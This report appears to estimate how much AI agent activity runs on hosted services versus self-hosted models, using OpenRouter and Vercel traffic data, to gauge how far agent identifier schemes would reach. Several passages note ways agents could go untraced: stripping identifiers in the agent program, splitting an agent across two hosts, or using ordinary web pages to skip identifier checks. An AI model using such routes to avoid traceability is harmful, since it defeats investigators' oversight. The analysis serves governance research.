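# How Much Capable AI Agent Activity Runs on Hosted Frontier Services and How Much on Self-Hosted Models

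## What is being estimated: where an agent's model runs and who can identify it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and takes actions over many steps. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs the program and uses the error messages to choose the next edit. Other agents search the web, book travel or move money. Researchers have proposed that agents carry identifiers, roughly as aircraft carry tail numbers, so that a bank or a website can tell which agent it is dealing with and an investigator can find out who was behind it. The companies that host models and serve them to customers over the internet are the obvious candidates to attach these identifiers, but an operator can also download a model and run it without any such company. This report estimates how much agent activity identifiers would cover if only the hosted services attached them. No public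 source counts all agent activity, so the estimate depends on where agents' models run.

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called the agent program. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units about as long as a short word, which providers use to measure and bill usage. The agent program calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output, and keeps a record of the task so far. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this layer scaffolding. Its example is AutoGPT, an early agent program that takes a high-level goal from the user and repeatedly has a language model produce some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Because the program and the model only exchange messages, they can run on different machines, and often do.

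Whether a model is open or closed depends on who can obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, so customers can use the model only through the developer or its partners. Whether a model is hosted or self-hosted depends on who operates it. An outside company runs a hosted model and answers customers' requests, while the agent's own operator runs a self-hosted model on machines it rents or owns. Closed models are nearly always hosted, the main exception being use inside the company that trained them. Open models can be either. Most public figures on "open" models come from hosted traffic, so a rising open share may mean only that customers have moved from one hosting company to another.

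### What an agent identifier is

Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe what an identifier would be. *Visibility into AI Agents* defines it most loosely, as something that indicates to certain parties whether an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. It could be a watermark in an image or a header on a request to a website. It might reveal only that some agent took part, or it might identify the particular agent and link to a card with information about the underlying system, the user and the developers.

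*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID more exactly, as a string that refers to a single instance of a system, together with a set of attributes. An instance is roughly one user's session, though a new one begins if the user regenerates an answer and continues from there. The attributes might include a system card (the developer's document on how a system works and how it did in tests), a list of past incidents, or the IDs of any agents that created this one. The recipient of an ID has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named author created it, and that it belongs to the agent making the request. Without the last check, an attacker could copy a genuine ID onto their own agent. The recipient also has to trust the author, a condition that the paper sets aside but that matters a great deal for self-hosted agents.

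Existing technical traces cannot reliably identify an individual agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that internet addresses change and that several users can share one. An access token works with a single service, so it cannot connect an agent's conduct at a bank with the same agent's conduct on a forum, or a sub-agent with the agent that created it. According to *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), several agents may also share one device, and one agent may use several devices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's ID from two things it may carry: identity binding, which ties the agent to a legally recognised person or company, and certification, which provides assurance about some property of the agent, such as the tools it can access. An agent can carry an ID without revealing its user's name to everyone it deals with.

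One reason to start with hosting companies is that they already see the model's inputs and outputs. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for any entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. They expect deployers to account for "a substantial fraction" of agent activity because the most capable models are available only through deployers, and because using a deployer may be more convenient than running a model oneself. The paper dates from January 2024 and does not estimate the fraction. The first reason could weaken if open-weight models catch up, and the second if they become easier to run. The size of the fraction matters because *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that certifying the companies could be ineffective if large numbers of users modify and deploy their own agents.

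### Five places where the model can run

| Where the model runs | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who could attach an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service, or a cloud company that the developer has licensed | The developer, the cloud company or both | The same companies |
| An inference host: a company that runs open-weight models and sells access | The host | The host |
| Rented machines that the operator controls | The operator | The operator |
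| The operator's own machines | The operator | The operator |
| Inside an AI company, for its own work | The company | The company |

When a developer runs its own model, the seller's name does not show who can see prompts and answers. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft, and Anthropic describes two arrangements for this. In the first, Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's Azure cloud; prompts and answers stay within Azure, and Anthropic receives only usage metadata and whatever its safety systems flag. In the second, prompts and answers go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. Record retention also varies. Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives 30 days as the standard for commercial customers, with an option for some organisations to have nothing retained. A host could attach an identifier to an output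 without storing the output, but an investigator who presented that identifier two months later might find no matching record.

Hosts generally know which account an agent is using. Anthropic, for example, forbids companies that build Claude Code into their products from paying for or reselling Claude usage on behalf of their end users. Each end user has to sign in with their own Anthropic key, Claude subscription or cloud credential. The account gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it isn't an identifier in Chan's sense, because one account can run many agents.

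An inference host is in the same technical position as a developer, and it counts as a deployer. But a customer who dislikes the host's identifier can look for the same weights at another host or download them, while a developer's customer cannot take a closed model elsewhere. A website also cannot tell from a model's name which company ran it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identity of a model from that of a configured agent and that of a running process, and observe that two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently.

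On rented machines, the operator loads the weights and runs the software that serves the model, while a cloud company supplies the hardware. *IDs for AI Systems* classes both this and use on the operator's own hardware as decentralised. The cloud company takes no part in the exchange between program and model, but it can readily observe how much computing the customer uses. The visibility paper suggests that this would be enough to notice large deployments, and that cloud companies could then ask those customers for proof that they had put identifiers or similar measures in place. Small deployments would go unnoticed. The loss of privacy would also be large, because a handful of companies dominate rented computing and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

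When an operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside company helps run it. The only outsiders who see anything are the websites and services the agent contacts, and they see its requests to them but not its instructions. The operator would have to attach the identifier, which is not technically difficult. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for agent identity, lets an operator create an agent's cryptographic keys without contacting any external service, and lets anyone check signatures with the public key alone. Such a signature is evidence that the same key holder is acting again, but not of which model is running or who the key holder is.

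*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the weakness in earlier schemes more generally. The first visible IDs for agents were voluntary and came without security guarantees, and later schemes with cryptographic credentials assume an honest host. With self-hosting, the host is the party whose honesty is in question. An operator can also duplicate the weights and run many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to particular hardware.

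Chan's papers instead approach this through the services that agents need. A bank could refuse agents that lack an identifier, or limit how fast they can make requests. An agent might get around this by using the ordinary web page as a person would, instead of the interface built for software. These restrictions would also affect honest self-hosters. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that they could be locked out of services, or forced to use a deployer, unless they have an easy way to obtain IDs. Its model for this is Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that automated the issue of security certificates to websites, but it leaves the practical details to future work.

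Agents used inside AI companies are probably the easiest for those companies to identify and the hardest for outsiders to count. The company runs the model, usually controls the agent program, and holds whatever logs exist. The visibility paper explicitly counts internal use as deployment, but public sources tend to miss it. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, leaves out company-internal products. A scheme run by hosting companies would cover this activity only if they applied it to their own agents as well as their customers'.

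### Two cases where the labels mislead

Claude Code running on a programmer's laptop is a hosted agent by the test of where the model runs. The code is on the laptop, the commands run there, and by default the program keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the laptop's disk for 30 days. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the program sends the user's prompts and the model's outputs over the network, to Anthropic or to whichever licensed cloud the user has chosen. Claude Science, another Anthropic application, is also a hosted agent, even when a customer runs it on a Linux server it controls. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, the datasets stay on that server, apart from what Claude reads into the conversation, while the model runs on Anthropic's service.

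Where the agent program runs still affects whether the model's provider can attach an identifier to its web requests. When Claude Code runs on a laptop and contacts a website, Anthropic's servers generate the text that triggers the request, but the laptop sends it. An identifier from Anthropic would reach the website only if the agent program passed it on, and a user who controls the program could strip it out. When a customer uses Claude Code on the web, the program runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and all outbound traffic goes through a security proxy, where the company could add an identifier. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent also acts from a hosted virtual computer, and it was the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' survey that signed its web requests cryptographically.

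Hosted activity is therefore an upper limit on what a scheme limited to hosted services could identify. *IDs for AI Systems* describes another way an agent could go unidentified. A user can write a program that combines the outputs of two hosted models into one agent, so that each host sees only its own instance and not the whole agent.

An identifier scheme can cover an open-weight model if a cloud provider runs it. When a company pays the provider for each request, the provider is an inference host, because it handles every prompt and answer and could attach an identifier to each output. If the company instead rents bare machines from the same provider and loads the same weights onto them, it is self-hosting, and the provider sees mainly how much computing time it used. In doubtful cases, the test is who operates the software that serves the model. By this test, a model that a provider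 runs for one customer on machines reserved for that customer is hosted.

"Open" can also describe the agent program. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 7 of their 30 agents publish the code of the program or its framework, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Nearly all 30 still rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are closed model families from three companies. This fits the expectation that hosted services dominate, but it is weak evidence on shares of activity because the survey counts products, not how much each one does. Its criteria also exclude development frameworks that take engineering skill to set up, where one would expect to find many self-hosters.

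### The order of work

Getting from the five places to a figure for coverage, the share of agent activity inside an identifier scheme, takes seven steps.

1. Choose a unit. Tokens, requests, spending and completed tasks can give quite different shares for the same activity.
2. Count the traffic at gateways, services that pass requests on to many models and providers and can therefore compare them.
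3. Scale up to all hosted use, because customers who go straight to a developer never appear in a gateway's figures.
4. Add self-hosted use. Neither gateways nor hosts record it, so the evidence is indirect.
5. Filter by capability. A small model that loses track of a task after a few steps should not weigh the same as one that can work unattended for hours.
6. Measure how fast the shares are moving, since a scheme designed now would operate under later ones.
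7. Calculate coverage: divide the activity in the participating places by the total, in the chosen unit, and state whether the total includes the AI companies' internal use.

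## Choosing what to count: tokens, requests, spending or completed tasks

Closed-weight models can look dominant or barely ahead in the same traffic, depending on the unit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studies records of paid requests on OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to more than 400 models through one account. In the week of 13 April 2026, closed-weight models received 54.8% of requests, processed 51.6% of tokens and accounted for 84.7% of customers' spending.

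Price explains nearly all of the gap. If open-weight models received the rest of the traffic, customers paid on average about five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. The average request to an open model was also about 14% longer, so closed models had a slightly larger share of requests than of tokens. None of these figures measures self-hosting, because OpenRouter sends every request to a hosting provider.

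### What each unit rewards

The main advantage of tokens is that every host can count them, including an operator who runs the model at home. Their main fault is that long inputs inflate the count. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent program normally resends the whole record of the task at every step. If an agent's first call has 10,000 input tokens and the record grows by 5,000 with each step, the agent has sent 325,000 tokens after ten calls and 1,150,000 after twenty. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the tokens by about 3.5, though the second half of the task may be no harder or more useful than the first.

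Hosts avoid some of this repeated work by caching, which means storing the processed beginning of a prompt and reusing it in the next call. They usually charge less for cached tokens, but those tokens still count in full towards the total. Borri and colleagues find in their stock-return paper that cache reads rose from almost nothing in 2024 to between two-fifths and half of all OpenRouter tokens by April 2026.

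The number of tokens an agent uses can vary widely between runs of the same task. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, recorded agents working on benchmark tasks and then ran the agents again. At the 95th percentile, a rerun used 4.98 times as many input tokens as the original session. A token total therefore reflects both how much work the agents did and how many tokens they happened to use on each task.

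Counting requests avoids the problem of growing inputs, but it treats a small job and one step of a large job as equal. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a breakdown of OpenRouter requests by type of task that shows how much this matters. OpenRouter used an automated classifier to label about 0.1% of its requests from 14 June to 11 October 2026.

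| Type of task | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Tokens per request | Closed models' share of tokens | Closed models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks (running workflows, planning, web search) | 13.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 48,282 | 24.0% | 74.1% |
| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 61,007 | 26.2% | 70.9% |
| Extracting and converting data | 18.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 6,783 | 35.5% | 78.6% |
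| Everything else | 56.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 9,477 | 30.0% | 76.4% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19,838 | 27.1% | 74.4% |

Agent and coding tasks together make up a quarter of the requests and two-thirds of the tokens. Classification and tagging has the most requests of any label, at 26.5%, but only 6.7% of the tokens. A company that sorts a million customer messages into categories would add heavily to a count of requests without running anything most people would call an agent.

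Spending gives more weight to work that customers are willing to pay more for. A company that pays five times as much for a closed model presumably expects a benefit, such as fewer failed tasks. But contracts, habit and the trouble of switching also keep customers on expensive models, and a price cut can change the shares even if usage stays the same. If closed-model developers had halved their prices in that April week and customers had done the same work, the closed share of spending would have fallen from 84.7% to 73.5%.

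Self-hosting is a bigger problem for this unit. An operator who runs a model pays for machines, electricity and perhaps staff, but receives no bill per token. A total that includes only what customers paid for model access therefore counts self-hosted activity as zero.

Completed tasks would come closest to what most people mean by activity. Gretz and colleagues say that agents issue tens to hundreds of model calls per task, and the dataset they released has 241,674 calls in 10,056 sessions, or about 24 per session. If every agent and coding request in OpenRouter's sample belonged to a session of that length, and every other request were a whole task, agent and coding work would make up little more than 1% of tasks. These assumptions are crude, since customers' sessions may be longer or shorter than benchmark sessions and an ordinary chat often takes several requests. Still, agent and coding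 work could account for two-thirds of activity or about a hundredth, depending on which reasonable unit is used.

Gateways are poorly suited to counting completed tasks because they record requests but usually not whether the code ran or the customer got their refund. The closest thing to a count of finished work comes from Vercel, a cloud company that runs a gateway mainly for businesses' applications. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) counts successful generations of images and video, since the models that make them aren't billed by the token. Even in these figures, a model's share depends on the unit. xAI's Grok Imagine made 42% of the videos in June 2026 but accounted for 19% of the spending on video.

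For an identity scheme, the most relevant unit would be actions with effects outside the agent's workspace, such as payments, messages to strangers and changes to a live website, because that is when a bank or website would want to check an identifier. The recipients could count these actions more easily than the hosts could, but without identifiers they often can't tell an agent's request from a person's. The scheme itself would therefore have to produce much of the data needed to measure its coverage this way.

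### How agentic tokens are identified

Most figures on "agentic" use of OpenRouter are based on a code in each response that records why the model stopped. One possible value means it stopped to call a tool. Both papers by Borri and colleagues count all input and output tokens of a request that ends this way as agentic and all other tokens as non-agentic. By this rule, the agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

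The rule misses the last call of every task, because the agent's final answer doesn't end in a tool call even though its input holds the whole record of the task. In the ten-step example above, the last call would have 55,000 of the 325,000 input tokens, so the rule would leave out 17% of them. With twenty steps it would leave out 9%. The rule also misses agents that don't use the standard format for tool calls. Some programs have the model write its next action as ordinary text and then extract the action from that text. At the gateway, this looks like conversation.

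The rule also counts activity that is hardly agentic. The stock-return paper gives the example of a user who asks for the temperature in Rome, which leads the model to call a weather service. That exchange has one tool call and nobody would need an identifier for it, but about half of its tokens would count as agentic. Developers also sometimes define a "tool" only to make a model return data in a fixed format, in which case no outside software runs. Since the rule applies to each response as a whole, a response with five tool calls counts the same as a response with one.

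OpenRouter's classifier offers a partial check on the tool-call rule. From June to September 2026, about 71% of all tokens were agentic by that rule. The classifier put 33.3% of tokens in agent tasks, or 66.5% if coding is included. The similarity of 71% and 66.5% is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups may not contain the same requests. A request for one short function that a person pastes into a file is labeled as coding, although no agent is involved. The classifier also puts security audits and DevOps (setting up and running servers) under "everything else", although they average 47,334 and 69,920 tokens per request and look very much like agent work. The classifier's own error rate adds further uncertainty.

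Closed models' share depends much more on the choice of unit than on the definition of an agent. Across the four groups in the table, their share of tokens runs from 24.0% to 35.5% and their share of spending from 70.9% to 78.6%. Defining "agentic" differently might move the result by several percentage points, while switching from tokens to dollars moves it by more than forty.

### A test for capable and consequential activity

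Traceability matters much more for some agent activity than for the rest, and two conditions would help identify where it matters most.

An agent is capable if its model can finish tasks of a stated length at a stated success rate. Researchers usually express the length as a time horizon, the time the task would take a skilled person. They can use public data to apply most of this test to hosted use, because gateways record which model served each request and whether the response ended in a tool call.

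An action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent's workspace and either affects people other than the operator or is hard to undo. That includes paying an invoice, emailing a stranger and changing the code of a live service, but not summarising a file or drafting a letter that a person will check before sending. This test can't be applied directly to public data, and task labels are the most obvious proxy.

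Four of OpenRouter's labels are the strongest signs that an agent is acting on a system: workflow execution, shell execution (running commands on a computer), file reading and writing, and the coding label for DevOps configuration. Together they account for 11% of requests, 31% of tokens and 26% of spending. Closed models have 24% of the tokens in this group and 73% of the spending, almost the same as in the whole sample. So this filter doesn't support the idea that customers reserve closed models for work where the agent acts. The filter is weak, though, because reading a file changes nothing and a workflow may run in a test environment. Finance and trading, where an action could move real money, has only 0.4% of tokens, and OpenRouter lists it outside the agent group.

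At first sight, Vercel's data suggest the opposite. In June 2026 back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administration, used 5% of the tokens on its gateway and 14% of the spending, so their tokens cost nearly three times the average. Business uses had 46% of tokens and 60% of spending, while consumer uses had 43% and 26%. Anthropic received 61% of all spending on the gateway, and at least 72% in each of the three uses where Vercel thinks mistakes cost the most: coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. Google's models processed 57% of the tokens for personal assistants and less than 2% of those for coding agents. Open-weight models processed 29% of all tokens but received under 4% of spending.

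Vercel interprets its data to mean that companies send high-volume work to cheap models and keep high-risk work on the best ones. That is plausible, but spending alone can't establish it. Anthropic's models are expensive, so Anthropic will tend to have a large share of spending wherever customers use them, and the types of work they use them for will look expensive. Treating high spending as a sign of high stakes is then circular, since it labels work high-stakes partly for using expensive models. Token shares for each type of work would help separate price from stakes, but Vercel publishes them for only a few combinations of company and use, and gives no open-weight share by type of work.

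Vercel values every token at the published list price, because some customers bring their own accounts with the model companies, so its spending figures don't reflect negotiated discounts. Its open-weight shares count only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). The 29% figure is conservative because it excludes open models from other companies.

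### Whether agent use shows up in hiring

Little evidence on the effects of agents is independent of token prices. The most ambitious study is the job-market paper by Borri and colleagues, who examine whether companies more exposed to the growth of agents later advertised fewer jobs.

They start with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter. For each listed US company, they then estimate how strongly its share price moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole market, and call the result the company's agentic beta. The beta reflects how investors seem to think agents will affect a company, so a company that uses no agents can still have a high one. They combine the betas with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries.

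The main comparison uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. It fixes each company's beta three days before the release, so that later share prices can't influence it, and compares job postings after the release with the average for July to September. Companies whose beta was one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in postings over the next six months, after controls for industry and company characteristics. Before the release, postings at companies with high and low betas showed no significant difference in any month, which gives some support to the idea that they would have moved together without the release.

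Separate betas for closed-weight and open-weight agentic tokens give different results. For the closed-weight beta, the six-month estimate is 4.67% lower growth, nearly the same as for all agents. For the open-weight beta, it is 0.22% higher growth, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this suggests that agents on closed models were changing what companies do while agents on open models weren't, and so that spending is a better measure of agents' effects than token counts.

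There are several reasons to be cautious about that reading:

- Investors' reactions to the two kinds of use had to come from a period when agents were still a small part of OpenRouter's traffic, 8% to 9% of tokens from June to September 2025. If open-weight agentic use was small and erratic then, its beta would be mostly noise, and noise pushes an estimate towards zero.
- The event was the release of a closed-weight company's product. A study built around a major open-weight release might favour open models.
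- The authors run a separate regression for each beta. The figures they report imply a 95% range for the open-weight estimate of roughly 2.5% lower to 2.9% higher growth. That excludes an effect as large as the closed-weight one but leaves room for a modest effect.
- OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and probably has more than its share of software developers, so growth in its traffic is only a rough signal of growth in agent use generally.

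Another paper by the same authors sorts companies by exposure to AI use and compares their later share returns. The gap in returns between the most and least exposed companies was larger for closed-model use (0.516 percentage points a week) than for open-model use (0.230, not significant), which fits the hiring result. But when companies were sorted by exposure to agentic tokens alone, the gap was only 0.024 and not significant, against 0.461 for non-agentic tokens. Returns and hiring needn't agree, but a measure of agent exposure that predicts hiring but not returns needs more testing before anyone relies on it heavily.

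The hiring study also matters less for identifiers than it may seem to because all the open-weight use in it ran on companies' servers, so it has no evidence about self-hosted agents. Hiring is also only one kind of consequence. An agent that sends fraudulent messages or breaks into a server may do a great deal of harm without changing how many people any listed company wants to employ, and investigators would most want to trace agents like that.

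### Reporting in at least two units

Any estimate of the closed or hosted share should use both tokens and spending, for the same traffic over the same period, and include requests where the source gives them. Tokens give more weight to cheap, high-volume and repetitive work, while spending gives more weight to expensive models. The share of completed tasks could still fall outside the range between the two if one kind of model needs many more tokens to finish a job.

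Including self-hosted tokens in a spending total requires assigning them a price. The simplest choice is what inference hosts charge for the same model, stated as an assumption because an operator's real costs depend on how heavily the machines are used.

A conclusion that holds in both tokens and spending probably doesn't depend on the choice of unit. In the April week, closed models had more than half of OpenRouter's traffic however one counted. In the sample from June to October, they had 27% of the tokens and 74% of the spending, so "most agent activity runs on closed models" would be true in dollars and false in tokens. Giving both numbers is better here than averaging them, because the average, 51%, would measure neither tokens nor spending.

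## Reading the traffic of model gateways

OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway are the two gateways that regularly publish figures on which models their customers use. Building a monthly series from either requires obtaining the counts, deciding which models are open, separating agents from other use, keeping the definitions fixed, and noting when the company revises past figures. Published shares for the same gateway and month can differ by several points, and the most likely reason is usually a changed definition or a revision.

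### Getting the counts

OpenRouter's public site ranks models by use, and the company has given some researchers much more detailed records. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by people at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from about two years of requests. The records included each request's time, model, host and token counts, and whether it used tools, but none of its text.

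Two papers extend the record into 2026. The job-market paper by Borri and colleagues gives monthly totals up to September. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares investors' responses to two Chinese open-weight models and estimates OpenRouter's traffic for three separate weeks. The two sets of figures agree well. Borri and colleagues count 248.4 trillion tokens in July 2026, an average of 56 trillion a week, and Taboga estimates 58 trillion for the week of 20 July. His estimates for January 2025 and January 2026 are also within 10% of their weekly averages for those months.

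Borri and colleagues find that the weekly growth of agentic tokens has a standard deviation of about 36%, so one week can be far from the trend without meaning much. Their September 2026 figure of 483 trillion tokens covers only the first 27 days. At the same daily rate, the full month would come to about 537 trillion.

Vercel has reported on the previous month's traffic every month since May 2026, and it also runs a live leaderboard of models and applications. It publishes shares and growth rates, but describes its total only as tens of trillions of tokens a month. OpenRouter processed 188 trillion tokens in June. The two are better kept as separate series, because they can't be pooled well without an exact total for Vercel.

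### Deciding which models are open

Aubakirova and colleagues classify models as open or closed by whether their weights are publicly available. Each model has to be classified individually, because some developers release both kinds. OpenAI and Google are best known for closed models, but their open models processed 1.65 trillion and 0.82 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. Classifying by developer would wrongly count those tokens as closed-model traffic.

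The list also goes out of date quickly. In its August report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Vercel calculated that 81% of July's tokens ran on models that hadn't been on its gateway six months earlier. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*, an account of Vercel's November report, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Without updates, a list that classified every model in January would have had no label for most of July's traffic.

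A model's status can change after launch too. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it described the model as open but had only scheduled the release of the weights, so nobody outside Moonshot could have hosted K3 until they came out. A strict rule would count K3 as closed until then and open afterwards, while a simpler rule would count it as open from launch. Either is defensible if applied consistently, but the strict rule better fits the question of who could attach an identifier.

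Borri and colleagues could not classify some models as open or closed. They left these models, which account for 6% of OpenRouter's agentic tokens, out of both series. If all of them were open, or all closed, the split would move by up to six percentage points.

Vercel classifies models in two ways. For shares of tokens and spending, it goes by the provider and counts only the same four developers as before, so the open share excludes OpenAI's GPT-OSS and any Qwen model from Alibaba that another company hosts. Vercel also estimates that about one in eight enterprise customers used open models in June, and for that figure it classifies by the model itself, whoever serves it.

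OpenRouter's figures suggest how much the four-developer rule can miss. Open-weight models from the ten largest developers of such models on OpenRouter processed 33.8 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai processed 17.7 trillion, just over half, and some of that ran on other companies' servers, which Vercel's rule would also exclude. The four may have a larger share of open use on Vercel, where DeepSeek dominates. But the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz says Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3 are among the models that have since changed the open-weight ranking, and Vercel's rule leaves out all three developers.

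Sorting models by country does not separate open models from closed ones, because some Chinese models are closed. Aubakirova and colleagues divide models into Chinese and the rest of the world. Over their year of data, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China 70%. The remaining 3% or so is presumably closed Chinese models, with some rounding. Chinese and US totals would not add up to all traffic either, since models from Mistral, a French company, accounted for 2.92 trillion tokens over the same period. Any unclassified models would widen the gap.

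### The split on OpenRouter

No single source uses one definition to track OpenRouter's split between open and closed models from early 2025 to autumn 2026, so the series has to combine several sources. Taboga's estimates count only the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The remainder includes some closed models from other developers, so it is an upper limit on the open share.

| Period | Closed models counted | Closed share of tokens | Remainder | Source |
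|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Four US developers | 64% | 36% | Taboga |
| May to September 2025 | All | about 80% | about 20% | A study cited by Taboga |
| Late 2025 | All | about two-thirds | about one-third | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Week of 19 January 2026 | Four US developers | 62% | 38% | Taboga |
| Week of 13 April 2026 | All | 51.6% | 48.4% | The stock-return paper by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski |
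| Week of 20 July 2026 | Four US developers | 23% | 77% | Taboga |
| 14 June to 11 October 2026 | All, in a sample of 0.1% of requests | 27.1% | 72.9% | Borri and colleagues |

The open share doesn't seem to have climbed steadily. It may have been no higher in January 2026 than in the week of January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, and it was probably lower in between. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that the balance had reached an equilibrium, with open models at roughly 30%. By July 2026, the closed models of the four US developers had fallen to 23% of tokens, so most of the shift happened within about six months.

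The closed models' share fell because total traffic grew faster than theirs, not because customers abandoned them as a group. Taboga estimates that the four developers' closed models processed 4.61 trillion tokens in the January 2026 week and 13.19 trillion in the July week. Their traffic nearly tripled while the total grew almost eightfold. Some customers certainly did switch, but an identity scheme run by the four developers would still have had more activity to label in July than in January.

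The last two rows are consistent with each other, because the 27.1% share for all closed models is at least as large as the 23% share for four developers' closed models. The difference would leave about four percentage points for other closed developers if the split stayed constant all summer, which it may not have.

### Separating agentic use

The agentic token data that OpenRouter gave Borri and colleagues begin on 18 January 2025. The agentic share was 0.3% that month, stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September, and then rose every month for a year.

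| Month | Agentic share | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Other tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.8 | 19.6 |
| October 2025 | 10.3% | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| November 2025 | 11.8% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| January 2026 | 29.5% | 9.1 | 21.7 |
| February 2026 | 44.8% | 21.5 | 26.4 |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 38.9 | 38.0 |
| April 2026 | 53.9% | 49.2 | 42.0 |
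| May 2026 | 56.3% | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | 120.2 | 68.2 |
| July 2026 | 67.3% | 167.2 | 81.2 |
| August 2026 | 70.8% | 268.9 | 111.0 |
| September 2026 (to the 27th) | 76.8% | 371.1 | 112.2 |

Other use grew from 19.6 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 112.2 trillion a year later, but agent use grew much faster and overtook it. Some of the increase probably reflects longer tasks rather than more of them, but the monthly totals don't show how much.

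Early in the series, the agentic share reached 15.4% in May 2025 and fell back to 8.5% in June, while total tokens hardly changed. A large application arriving and then leaving could have caused this, and so could a change in how OpenRouter recorded responses. Either way, a trend that starts in May would look quite different from one that starts in June.

*DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* reports that just under a quarter of requests on Vercel's gateway in May 2026 ended in a tool call, and that these requests carried well over half of all tokens. OpenRouter's agentic share of tokens that month was 56.3%. Because the two companies attract different customers, their similar figures are some evidence that agents accounted for more than half of tokens on gateways generally by then.

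The split of agentic tokens between open and closed models is harder to find. Borri and colleagues built a separate weekly series for each and found a correlation of only 0.04 between their growth rates. If general demand for agents drove both, they should rise together, and if customers were mostly swapping one kind for the other, one should fall when the other rises. A correlation near zero suggests that neither effect dominates from week to week, perhaps because separate groups of applications use the two kinds.

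Published totals imply that open and unclassified models had at least 62% of OpenRouter's agentic tokens from June to September 2026. In that period, 71.3% of all tokens were agentic. Closed models had 27.1% of all tokens in the classified sample, which covers nearly the same period. If every closed-model token were agentic, closed models would have had 38% of agentic tokens (27.1 divided by 71.3). The task labels suggest a larger share for open and unclassified models, about 75%, because closed models had 24.0% of agent tasks and 26.2% of coding tasks, an average of about 25%.

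The same calculation barely narrows down the closed share of agentic tokens in April. Closed models had 51.6% of all tokens in the one week with a figure, and 53.9% of the month's tokens were agentic, so closed models could have had anything from about 10% to 96% of agentic tokens. The open share was high enough only from the summer on for the totals alone to show that most agentic tokens on OpenRouter went to open models.

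### Vercel's figures and their revisions

Vercel's own reports for July and August 2026 give the open-weight share of tokens up to July. The figures for August and September come from press accounts. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gives 56% for August, the first month in which open models processed more tokens on the gateway than closed ones. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), posted on 19 October, puts the share at over 70% for the first time, and the investor newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* gives more than 71% for September. The heise and Banyan Hill figures are close, but neither account explains how Vercel counted.

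| Month of traffic | Vercel's July and August reports | Accounts of the September report | Accounts of September's data | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 10% | 7% | |
| April 2026 | 11% | 13% | | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | | | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | | | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | | 56% | | 14% |
| September 2026 | | | over 71% | about 23% |

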